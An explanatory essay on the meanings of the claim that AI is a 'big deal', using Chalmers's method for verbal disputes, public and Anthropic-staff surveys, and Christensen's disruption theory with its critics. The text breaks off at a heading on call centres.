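# What It Means to Call AI a "Big Deal": Disruption, Transformation, Catastrophe and How to Specify the Claim

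## What people mean when they say AI is a big deal

"AI is a big deal" is a loose way of saying that artificial intelligence will matter greatly to society. Executives, economists and safety researchers say it, and others deny it. Some who say it mean that AI will disrupt a few industries. Others mean a change as large as electrification or the industrial revolution, and some mean a disaster that could end human history. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, and a person can reasonably accept one and reject the rest.

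Suppose two economists, Mira and Paul, make the same forecasts about AI. Both expect that by 2036 it will do about a tenth of the work that office staff do today, and that most people who lose tasks to it will find other work. They expect it to add half a percentage point a year to growth in rich countries, and they put the chance of an AI disaster killing more than a million people by then at 1%. Mira concludes that AI is a big deal, and Paul concludes from the same forecasts that it isn't. They disagree because Mira is comparing AI with the smartphone and Paul is comparing it with the industrial revolution. Nothing that happens by 2036 could show which of them is right, because they expect the same things to happen. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently.

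In real arguments, the two sides usually also disagree about some forecast, and neither can tell from the phrase "big deal" which forecast it is.

### The basic terms

No definition of AI is generally accepted. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) follows mainstream usage and treats AI as a set of computational techniques rather than any one application, a definition broad enough to include spam filters. Most people who argue about AI in 2026 mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code.

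Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The programmer Willison reports this usage in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* and calls the term "infuriatingly hard to define". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay written jointly by two camps with very different expectations, sets a stricter standard for what it calls strong AGI. Such a system can learn, adapt to new situations and operate on its own at least as well as top humans. It can also do virtually all the cognitive work they can, equally well, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

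These terms overlap in use. At one point the joint essay uses "strong AGI" loosely for AI that is "more important than any other technology ever developed", and notes that other people call the same thing superintelligence, or just AGI. This defines AGI by its effect on the world instead of by its abilities. AGI would then be a big deal by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build AI that meets the definition.

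Capability and diffusion are easier to define but at least as easy to confuse. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and institutions. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example. A company builds a better language model, and somebody turns it into a better tool for legal research. Diffusion begins only at the next step, when somebody has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool en masse.

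Years can pass between the first step and the last, even when the technology works well. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. They also give a smaller example from ChatGPT. Its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available in a menu for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them. Use rose sharply with the release of GPT-5, which picks a suitable model automatically.

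A general-purpose technology is one that starts with much room for improvement and becomes widely used, with many purposes and many spillovers into other fields. Electricity is the standard example, and the steam engine and the computer are others. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, but they are not a general-purpose technology because they have so few uses.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

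AI works, and a great many people use it. The leading systems write and test software, solve research-level problems in mathematics, handle images and sound as well as text, and carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Estimates of how many people use them depend on the method. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, and estimates the number from usage data collected by Microsoft's own software, with corrections for other devices. On that measure, 18.8% of the world's working-age people and 33.0% of Americans of that age used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). Pollsters get higher figures for the United States. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier,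 as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), which reports a May survey for Elon University, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Use in a single week should be lower than use in general, so differences in wording and method must explain much of the spread. Heavy use is less common but growing fast. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

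So when people who know these facts deny that AI is a big deal, they hardly ever mean that it doesn't work. They must mean something else, and the phrase "big deal" gives little indication of what.

### What the phrase leaves open

Mira and Paul could have saved themselves an argument by answering six questions.

- What changes? AI could be a big deal for translators while the economy as a whole barely moves. The change need not be economic at all: in Rainie and Anderson's survey 69% of American adults said that AI will weaken the bonds between people, which no growth figure would register.
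- By how much, and compared with what? An office where AI drafts the letters has changed less than an office that has closed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think hard about the effects of AI on whole societies, also call the automatic model picker in ChatGPT "a big deal for everyday users". Nobody misreads them there, because the sentence supplies its own scale. "AI is a big deal" has none.
- By when? If AI takes over bookkeeping in fifty years, today's bookkeepers will have retired, and if it does so in five, they will be looking for work. Rainie and Anderson found that 18% of Americans think AI already heavily influences their daily routine and another 45% expect it to within five years, while 16% expect that it never will significantly.
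- Through which AI, a capability or its diffusion? A model that passes every medical examination is news about capability, and a hospital that lets the model prescribe is news about diffusion.
- For good or ill? Two people may agree that AI will remake schooling and disagree about whether children will learn more. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports from Gallup polling in 37 countries that optimism outweighs concern overall, though worry runs high in Western countries.
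- With what probability? "AI could end most infectious disease" is a modest claim at 2% and an astonishing one at 90%, and people say it in the same words at both.

The fourth question is further complicated because AI systems are much better at some things than at others, so people may judge the same system differently depending on whether they look at its best or worst results. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review by the European think tank CFG, argues for focusing on AI's strengths, because people can choose to use it where it is strongest, as biologists did in predicting the shapes of proteins, and leave the rest alone. That seems right for many of the benefits, but it is less convincing for a job in which one bad failure undoes a hundred successes. The review also concedes that AI's weaknesses could do harm if people misapply it on a large scale.

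People who deny that AI is a big deal often call it "hype", a term that is no more precise. When CFG's researchers interviewed colleagues and experts in the European Union, some used the word for start-ups whose valuations had outpaced their profits, and others for spending on data centres that had outpaced revenue. Some meant companies that put an AI label on products with little AI in them, and others were talking about how soon new capabilities would arrive. An investor could believe, without contradiction, that AI shares are overpriced and that AI will transform medicine, and so agree both with people who say "hype" and with those who say "big deal".

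Whether anyone should act on the claim is a separate question from all six. A nurse may be certain that AI will remake hospitals and still have no better option than to keep nursing. Garfinkel (2018) made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to an audience already inclined to work on AI. He granted that AI will very likely be among the most transformative technologies, but denied that this alone makes working on it a good way to influence the future.

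### Fire, electricity and the internet

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, traces it to a Google town hall in 2018, where Pichai called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". At Davos in January 2020, he called it "one of the most profound things we're working on as humanity" (Bloomberg News, *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire*, 2020). In a later BBC interview, reported by Gizmodo, he kept the comparison with fire but strengthened the claim, calling AI the most profound technology that humanity will ever develop.

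Pichai does answer some of the six questions. He addressed what would change when he told the BBC that AI would play a foundational role in nearly every aspect of life, including health care, education, manufacturing and the way people consume information. He expects both good and ill, and in 2018 compared AI to fire, which "kills people, too" and whose downsides people had to overcome before they could harness it. In 2023 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the technology will "for sure, one day" be far more capable than anything seen before, which expresses certainty but gives no date. That prediction is about capability, whereas his examples from health care and education are about diffusion.

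Size is the hardest of the six to recover. Fire changed what people ate and where they could live, over a period longer than recorded history. Electricity changed factories and homes within a few generations, and economists can look for its effects in productivity statistics. Saying that AI exceeds both ranks the three without a unit of measurement, and it is hard to think of anything that could happen by 2035 that would count against the claim. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone open a later version of their paper with the Davos remark, and in the discussion they ask what it would mean to be more profound than fire or electricity. They also note that consultants and governments already say AI is "transforming" business or American life, though the changes they describe fall far short of another industrial revolution.

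Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Many readers took them for sceptics because of the title. They reply that their position would seem sceptical only in Silicon Valley, since they expect AI to have profound effects, and that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Their comparison is mostly about pace. They argue that a technology's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow even when capability advances quickly. They therefore use electricity as a guide to how AI will spread, whereas Pichai uses it to claim that AI will surpass electricity.

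Another pair of writers largely agree about AI's capabilities but disagree about how soon and how strongly those capabilities will affect people's lives. In early 2026 the AI executive Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", a viral essay that likened the moment to February 2020, when Covid was spreading and most people had not noticed. Unlike the comparison to fire, this one implies a timeline, and Shumer warned that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in what AI can do, might be one to five years off. Weeks, a writer who follows AI's effects on work, replied in *Fact checking AI claims* that capabilities are advancing fast but that the analogy is "fundamentally wrong" because the economic data do not support it.

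People can knowingly agree to the same sentence while meaning different things by it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an *Asterisk* essay with people who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within about a decade. Both sides agree in the essay that AI will be "(at least) as big a deal as the internet", though they admit that this is somewhat hard to formalize. They suggest that the world will come to differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of thirty years ago, and that predicting more would be like asking someone in 1990 to foresee what the internet would do. The words "at least" make the agreement possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, with much left for people to do. Their co-authors accept the internet as a minimum and expect AI to surpass it very rapidly.

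## When a disagreement is only about words

The two economists Mira and Paul make the same forecasts about AI but disagree about whether it is a big deal, so more data could not settle their argument. In real arguments, nobody starts with a list of what both sides expect, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement is only about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes what such arguments have in common and offers a practical way to detect them.

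He begins with a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. Some people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean. If "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel always faces him. Everyone agreed about how the man and the squirrel had moved, so once James had separated the two meanings, they had nothing left to argue about.

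### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers thinks that in many verbal disputes, but not all, each side has its own definition of a word and would accept the other's claim under the other's definition. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, against the naturalist Linnaeus. The two could agree that whales look like fish but have lungs and warm blood, and still argue, even though neither has a clear definition of "fish". People can also be wrong about what their own words mean. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. One person says she lied, because he carelessly assumes that any false statement is a lie, and another says she didn't. They agree about what Sue did, and the first would change his mind if he thought about the word for a minute.

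Chalmers therefore proposes a broader definition. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. If they also disagree about the facts, the dispute is only partly verbal. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence partly or wholly because they understand it differently.

On this definition, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Mira and Paul's dispute over "AI is a big deal" is verbal. Two engineers who mean the same thing by the phrase have a factual dispute if one expects AI to run laboratories by 2030 and the other expects progress to stall. So we can't assume that the public argument about AI's importance is entirely verbal or entirely factual.

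Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. But people who call a dispute verbal too quickly will stop arguing about something they needed to settle.

### Banning the word

To test for a verbal dispute, Chalmers recommends what he calls the method of elimination.

1. Ban the disputed word, and any synonyms that both sides recognize.
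2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If they find one, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, it was wholly verbal, apart from a rare exception.

Two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if they are arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, and they agree about its size and orbit, they will probably have little left to argue about once they drop the word "planet".

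The second step requires a way to tell when one disagreement is part of another, and Chalmers gives a rough test. The new disagreement is part of the old one if reasonable parties would accept the old sentence once they agreed that the new one is true, and reject it once they agreed that the new one is false. He excludes cases in which the only link is the word itself. For example, two people might stop arguing about whether Pluto is a planet once they agree that astronomers should respect tradition, but only because they would then know how to use "planet".

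Mira and Paul already make the same forecasts, including that AI will do about a tenth of today's office work by 2036. To test whether they still disagree, we can have them state their views without the words "big deal", "important", "transformative" and "hype". Paul says that AI will change the economy less than the industrial revolution did, and Mira says that it will change daily life at least as much as the smartphone did. Each already agreed with the other's claim. If they also agree about what governments and firms should do, they have no dispute left.

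Suppose instead that they use the same yardstick but forecast differently. Both will call AI a big deal if it takes over at least a quarter of today's office work by 2036. Mira now expects 40%, because she thinks firms will let AI close the monthly accounts and answer customers without anyone checking. Paul still expects 10%, because he thinks insurers and courts will require a named person to check everything. With the phrase "big deal" banned, they can state their disagreement in one sentence: "By 2036 most firms will let AI send out work that no employee has checked." Paul would raise his forecast and accept that AI is a big deal if he came to believe this, and Mira would lower hers and give up the claim if she stopped believing it. The sentence passes Chalmers's test, and it is about diffusion, since both may think that AI is already capable enough. It also gives them a reason to look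 at insurance contracts and error rates, which the phrase "big deal" did not.

Real disputes are often partly about words and partly about facts. If Mira and Paul differ in both their yardsticks and their forecasts, they may keep arguing after settling only one. The replacement sentence may also contain a vague word, such as "most" or "likely". Chalmers advises banning that word too and repeating the procedure.

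Chalmers's "subscript gambit" is a shortcut for disputes about what something is, such as "What is AGI?" Suppose one person says that AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and another says that it is AI that can learn any task a person can learn. They can call the first AGI-1 and the second AGI-2, and stop using "AGI" on its own. They can then ask whether they disagree about when AGI-1 will arrive, or about whether AGI-2 would be more dangerous. If they do, that is a better question to discuss than what AGI is.

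Some people will accept all this and still ask which of the two is *really* AGI. Chalmers answers that once the parties agree about everything else, the remaining question is about how people use a word, and they can settle it by studying usage. He compares this with arguing about the exact location of a single particle, which is normally just as pointless. The location would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on it, but nobody could find it by studying language. Studying language would, however, be enough to win a prize for knowing whether the man went round the squirrel.

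### Retreating to a safer claim

The examples so far assume that each speaker keeps to one meaning of "big deal", but some speakers change the meaning when they have to defend their claim. They assert a strong claim, defend a weak one when challenged, and then return to the strong one as if they had defended it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move in 2005 after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. Its inhabitants preferred to live in the bailey, a courtyard that was hard to defend. When attackers came, they withdrew to the motte, a mound with a cramped but secure tower, and they went back to the bailey when the attackers left.

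A consultant might tell a company's board that AI is a big deal and that the company must therefore rebuild every department within two years. When a director asks for evidence, the consultant answers that AI already writes software and that huge numbers of people use it, so it is undeniably a big deal. The director agrees, and the consultant presents a budget for rebuilding every department. The evidence supports the claim that AI is important, but not the stronger claim that the company must rebuild every department within two years. A columnist can do the same in the other direction by telling readers to ignore AI because it is "hype", and then, when challenged, defending only the claim that some AI start-ups are overvalued.

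A speaker who gives up the strong claim for good has done nothing wrong and may have learned something. The charge is also hard to prove against a group. If one employee of an AI company predicts the end of disease and a colleague calls AI a handy tool, a critic of "the industry" may mistake an honest disagreement between two people for dishonesty by one speaker.

Banning the phrase works well against the move, especially before anyone has offered evidence. If the director had first asked the consultant to state the claim without "big deal", the board would have heard a prediction about two years and every department, and could have asked for evidence.

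### Agreeing on a word and nothing else

A shared word can also hide a disagreement. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share a goal only because they use the same term. They argue that "AGI" has become so familiar from the press, research papers and marketing that readers assume everyone means the same thing by it. They think the vast majority of references to AGI have this problem, but they give examples rather than a count, so the size of that majority is their judgement.

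They do show that the term has many meanings. They list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn whatever task people train it for, and its performance on data it wasn't trained on. A system could be general in one of these senses but not another. They also object to OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because it reduces social and scientific questions to economic ones.

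Suppose that a ministry and a university set up a joint programme to build AGI. The official wants software that will do paid work cheaply. The professor wants a machine that learns as flexibly as a child does, whether or not anyone would pay for it. They seem to agree until they have to divide the money. This is verbal agreement in Chalmers's sense. His method can reveal it, because he recommends banning a word even when only one person has made a claim and nobody disputes it. If the official and the professor each had to describe the machine without saying "AGI", they would discover at the first meeting that they want different things.

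Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and pursue several more specific goals instead. One can accept their account of the problem without accepting this conclusion. They acknowledge that some researchers who favour AGI as a goal have avoided the illusion by calling for study of the disagreements behind the definitions.

### A disagreement that is not about words

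Some disagreements about AI remain no matter how they are worded. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what the American public expects of AI with what staff expect at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude and that published the study. Park (박정환, 2026) describes the method in a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, regardless of how widely it would be used.

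The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

This gap is probably about the future, though it too could be verbal, because "Nobel-level" is imprecise and the staff may apply it more generously than the public. If the staff had generally lower standards for matching a skilled professional, they should also have credited today's AI with more than the public did, and they largely didn't. This isn't conclusive, because the two groups could judge emails by the same standard and scientific discoveries by different ones.

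The groups also differed when asked about their own work. Sacher and colleagues report that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of this gap must come from the jobs themselves, since a programmer and a roofer could hold identical views about AI and give very different answers.

The researchers also looked for the source of the disagreement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to have similar views of how automation affects jobs, but they report different experiences with AI. Among members of the public who use it at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Park reports that when the researchers fed each person's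 answers into an economic model built by Anthropic, the median answers implied US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about time saved accounted for more of that difference than anything else. The growth rates depend on the model as well as the answers, and the respondents may never have thought of such numbers.

The samples have weaknesses. Members of the public had volunteered for an online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. They had also chosen to work for an AI company and presumably hope that it succeeds. That is a reason to be careful about trusting their forecasts, but the disagreement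 is still real. Public opinion may also be changing, since 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

If the researchers had asked only whether AI is a big deal, most people in both groups might well have said yes, and their answers would not have shown how much the groups disagree.

### Objections to asking for definitions

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested". People who argue about whether a country is democratic may agree about its elections, courts and inequality but weigh them differently because they value different things, and a dictionary could not settle that disagreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that Mulligan and colleagues argue the same about privacy and see the disagreement as useful, because it allows the concept to adapt as technology and society change.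 If "big deal" is such a concept, asking for a definition could suppress a real disagreement about values, or let whoever writes the definition decide the dispute.

"Big deal" is probably like this in part. A person who values friendship above income may think AI is a big deal because it will weaken the bonds between people, while someone who cares mainly about wages may not. They can still express this disagreement when they ban "big deal", as Chalmers's method requires. One can say that a lonelier country would be worse off even if it were richer, and the other can deny it. The method would fail only in the exceptional case that Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, though they would still have them. English has plenty of other words for what people hope and fear from AI, so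 banning "big deal" does not cause this problem.

The method also works without definitions. Ishmael and Linnaeus could find out what they disagreed about without defining "fish", and Mira and Paul never had to define "big deal". Gallie's argument is a good reason not to impose one official meaning on everybody, but it doesn't count against Chalmers, who doesn't want one. He expects most contested words in philosophy to be associated with several useful concepts, and recommends asking what people want to use the concept for.

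Another objection is that words have consequences. Chalmers accepts this, and distinguishes verbal disputes from *merely* verbal ones, in which nothing important depends on the word. Whether a killing counts as murder may be a question about a word, but a prison sentence depends on it. Similarly, if a contract gives an investor access to a company's AI models until the company builds AGI, the two sides could agree about everything the latest model can do and still have good reason to go to court over whether it is AGI. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also express a judgement, which remains however carefully their meanings are distinguished. "Big deal" expresses a milder one, and a minister who persuades colleagues that AI is a big deal may get a larger budget without forecasting what AI will do.

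In such cases people should keep the word, but they still gain from knowing what they are arguing about. If the question is whether AI research should get more money than flood defences, the ministers can debate that by comparing the costs and benefits of each. The parties to the contract have a harder problem because they have already signed. They should have named the tasks that a model must perform before the investor loses access.

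A more political objection is that vague words help people work together. A trade unionist worried about wages, a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about human extinction can all sign a statement that AI is a big deal and that governments should pay attention. If they had to define "big deal" first, they might never sign.

That is a fair defence of a slogan, but it works less well once a government listens and asks what the signatories want. The unionist may ask for retraining, the parent for age limits and the researcher for a halt to the most advanced training runs, and each may oppose using the coalition's influence for the other two demands. People with different reasons can still cooperate if they agree on a particular measure. All three might support a law requiring companies to report serious accidents without agreeing about how much AI matters.

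Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also go beyond a shared slogan in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the research institute RAND. They try to turn polarized debates into concrete strategies, and argue that humanity will get the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. Both conditions are broad, but a reader can reject either one without first deciding whether AI is a big deal.

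## Disruption: one arrangement displaced by another

The most modest claim people make when they call AI a big deal is that it will disrupt something. Disruption here means displacing an established product, practice, institution or concept, whatever the size of the total effect. Business scholars, however, use the word for a specific route by which a small company overtakes a large one, and some philosophers use it for the unsettling of social norms and ideas. Most other people just mean upheaval. AI could cause any one of these without the others.

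### How a small company overtakes a large one

The business sense comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who introduced his theory of disruptive innovation in 1995 and used it to explain why well-managed companies fail. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) describes the process. A leading company keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers, because they are usually the most profitable. Eventually the product is better than some customers need, while other people can't afford it. A newcomer with fewer resources offers these people something simpler and often cheaper, which the leader's main customers consider inferior. The leader barely responds, since it can earn more elsewhere. The newcomer then improves its product until the main customers switch too, and the leader loses its market even though each of its decisions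 made sense at the time.

The newcomer can start at the low end of an existing market. *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts* (Ojomo, 2025) gives the example of small steel mills, which in the 1960s made low-quality reinforcing bars, a business the big steelmakers were happy to abandon. By the 1990s and 2000s the small mills were making sheet steel as well. The newcomer can also create a new market among people who previously bought nothing. Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, so school librarians made do with carbon paper until other companies introduced personal copiers in the late 1970s.

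Netflix also began with customers whom the market leader, the rental chain Blockbuster, could ignore without losing much business. When Netflix launched in 1997, it sent films by post, which took several days. This was little use to typical Blockbuster customers, who picked out new releases on impulse, so Netflix instead attracted film buffs and early owners of DVD players. Streaming later allowed it to offer Blockbuster's customers a wider choice at a low price, and Blockbuster collapsed.

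Christensen and colleagues deny that Uber disrupted the taxi business. Uber launched in San Francisco, which already had a good supply of taxis, and its customers were mostly people who already used them. Few people thought its service was worse than a taxi's. Christensen and colleagues call Uber a sustaining innovation, which gives existing customers a better version of what they already buy, such as a razor with a fifth blade.

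Christensen and colleagues complain that researchers, writers and consultants now use "disruptive" for any innovation that shakes up an industry. Articles mentioned disruption more than 2,000 times in a single year, according to the World Economic Forum's *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen* (2015). They care about the label because it affects what managers should do. Established companies usually fight back when a rival targets their best customers, and they usually win. In Christensen's study of disk drives, only 6% of the newcomers that tried this succeeded. A rival that starts with neglected customers is easier to overlook, and the best response may be to set up a separate division. The narrow meaning is therefore useful to managers, but it is of little use to a taxi driver who has lost half his fares to Uber.

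### Does the theory fit its own examples?

In her *New Yorker* article *The Disruption Machine*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore (2014) describes the theory as "founded on panic, anxiety, and shaky evidence". She grants that it explains some business failures, as Poynter (2014) reports, but objects that Christensen built a general theory on a few handpicked cases, many of them flawed. She also accuses its advocates of circular reasoning. If an established company fails, they conclude that it must have failed to disrupt, and if a start-up fails, they say disruption always involves a lot of failure.

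Christensen agreed that people overuse the word but called the attack "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. He argued that theories develop over time and improve when people find their faults. His 2015 article partly answers the charge of circularity. Many online shops followed a disruptive path in the late 1990s and failed, and he and his co-authors say these failures only show where the theory stops applying. This position is consistent, but it means that knowing a company is on a disruptive path does little to help predict whether it will win.

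A year after Lepore's article, King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, tested the theory on 77 examples from two of Christensen's own books. They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts, including historians, engineers and business professors, with at least one for each case. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation. They asked about four things the theory predicts.

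| What should happen | Cases that fit, out of 77 | A case that did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms are steadily improving their products | 53 | Local butchers had used the same methods for decades before the big meatpackers arrived |
| The products come to exceed what customers need | 17 | Surgery before endoscopy: one expert asked whether it could have had "too little risk of death" |
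| Established firms are able to respond | 47 | Postal services had little control over wages and prices when email arrived |
| Established firms flounder | 48 | Traditional law schools still operate alongside online ones |

Only seven cases, or 9%, matched the theory on all four points. That is a poor result for examples that Christensen and his co-author had picked themselves, especially since King and Baatartogtokh resolved disagreements between experts on the same case in the theory's favor.

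The 9% figure probably makes the theory look worse than it is. At most 17 cases could have passed, because so few experts thought that products had outgrown customers' needs. The survey asked whether products had improved faster than *most* customers could absorb. In the 2015 version of the theory, products need only exceed the needs of *some* customers, and a newcomer that creates a new market may not depend on products exceeding customers' needs. But the question's wording doesn't affect the last row of the table, which shows that established firms survived in 29 of the 77 cases, although Christensen had said that disruptive newcomers displace the leaders "nearly every time".

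King and Baatartogtokh also found more ordinary explanations for many of the failures. The big American steelmakers, for example, had signed labour contracts with health and pension costs that they could not afford once they faced foreign competition. In at least 30% of the cases, so many newcomers entered a growing market that some were bound to beat the older firms. King and Baatartogtokh consider the theory useful as a warning against complacency, but not for predicting what most companies will do. In a set of replies (2016), Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock reject these conclusions, while Zuckerman asks whether both sides have overlooked what matters most in the theory.

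Ojomo, who works at an institute named after Christensen, uses the theory to forecast AI's future. He argues that organizations are adopting tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini first for narrow tasks that many of them regard as inessential. As the tools improve and get cheaper, he expects them to take over core work, as the small steel mills took over sheet steel. But products that start out inferior don't always catch up. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace medical imaging that uses radiation. Radiation imaging improved too, and ultrasound remained a tool for special purposes such as prenatal care. AI may well advance as Ojomo expects, but the best reason to think so is its rapid recent improvement, not the history of steel. Gemini is also a poor example of a small company challenging a big one, because it belongs to Google.

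### Unsettling norms and concepts

Christensen's theory is about companies and markets, but many of the changes people worry about with AI fall outside both. *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) proposes a broader idea that covers technologies that upset social relations, institutions, values or basic concepts. One of its examples is the mechanical ventilator. Before ventilators existed, a person who stopped breathing soon died. A ventilator can keep a body breathing after the brain has stopped working, so doctors and courts had to decide whether such a patient was alive. The ventilator was disruptive in this broader sense because it created a problem for the concept of death, regardless of its effect on the market for medical equipment.

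Hopster treats social disruption as a matter of degree and lists seven things that increase it:

- Depth. AI raises questions about responsibility and reasoning, which people long thought belonged only to humans. The floppy disk, which Christensen regarded as a model of disruption, raised no such questions.
- Range, or how many areas of life the technology affects.
- Strength of feeling. An artificial womb would delight or horrify people in a way that a better battery would not.
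- Moral importance. Genome editing raises harder ethical questions than coffee capsules do, although the capsules disrupted the coffee market and produce plastic waste.
- Uncertainty, both about what will happen and about what would be right.
- Speed.
- Irreversibility, which matters even more to the claim that AI will be transformative.

On this account, the printing press, electric lighting and the internet were all socially disruptive, and AI has the potential to be. The list is useful for finding effects that a market study would miss, but it can't be used to rank technologies, because Hopster leaves open how much each item should count. Two people could agree on all seven items and still disagree about whether AI is more disruptive than the printing press. Some of the items also measure the reaction to a technology more than its effects. For instance, he suggests that the amount of ethical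 reflection a technology invites is a sign of how disruptive it is. By that standard, AI would seem more disruptive whenever philosophers paid more attention to it, even if its effects hadn't changed.

Later work focuses more on the people who have to adjust. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, argue that these technologies make it harder for people to know which norms apply and to coordinate. They regard this as a real drawback, even when the result is moral progress. Birth control is one of the technologies they discuss. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) adds that some people can adapt more easily than others, so the harms and benefits tend to follow existing inequalities.

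The everyday sense of "disruption" is much looser. Hopster quotes dictionaries that define "disrupt" as throwing something into disorder or preventing it from continuing as usual. Nothing new has to replace the old. If an AI service fails for a day and an office can't answer its customers, the failure has disrupted the office, even if work returns to normal the next morning. So the headline "AI disrupts banking" could refer to a new competitor, a change in what people think a bank is for, or a temporary breakdown in service.

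### Why disruption does not measure size

None of these senses measures how much a technology matters in total. Streaming ruined the video-rental business, and some people lost their jobs or their shops. But video rental was a tiny part of the economy, and its former customers went on watching films at home, with more convenience and choice. Someone who correctly predicted in 1997 that the internet would destroy Blockbuster would have said almost nothing about how important the internet would be.

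Wastewater treatment is the opposite case. Hopster points out that a technology can have a huge influence on society mainly by sustaining what people already do. Modern cities could hardly function without treatment plants, but the plants now displace very little and the technology has not changed radically in a century, so Hopster calls it socially sustaining. That classification depends on the period, since the first sewage works did replace older ways of getting rid of waste. It also depends on the practice being considered. Green energy lets people keep using a lot of electricity, but it threatens coal mines.

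The same could happen with AI. If image generators put most stock photographers out of work, that would be disruption with little effect on the wider economy. If AI helped chemists find a drug for a disease that had no treatment, it might save many lives without displacing any existing product. We therefore can't conclude that AI matters as much as electricity from a list of industries it will disrupt, or that it matters little because few industries have collapsed.

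### Call centres

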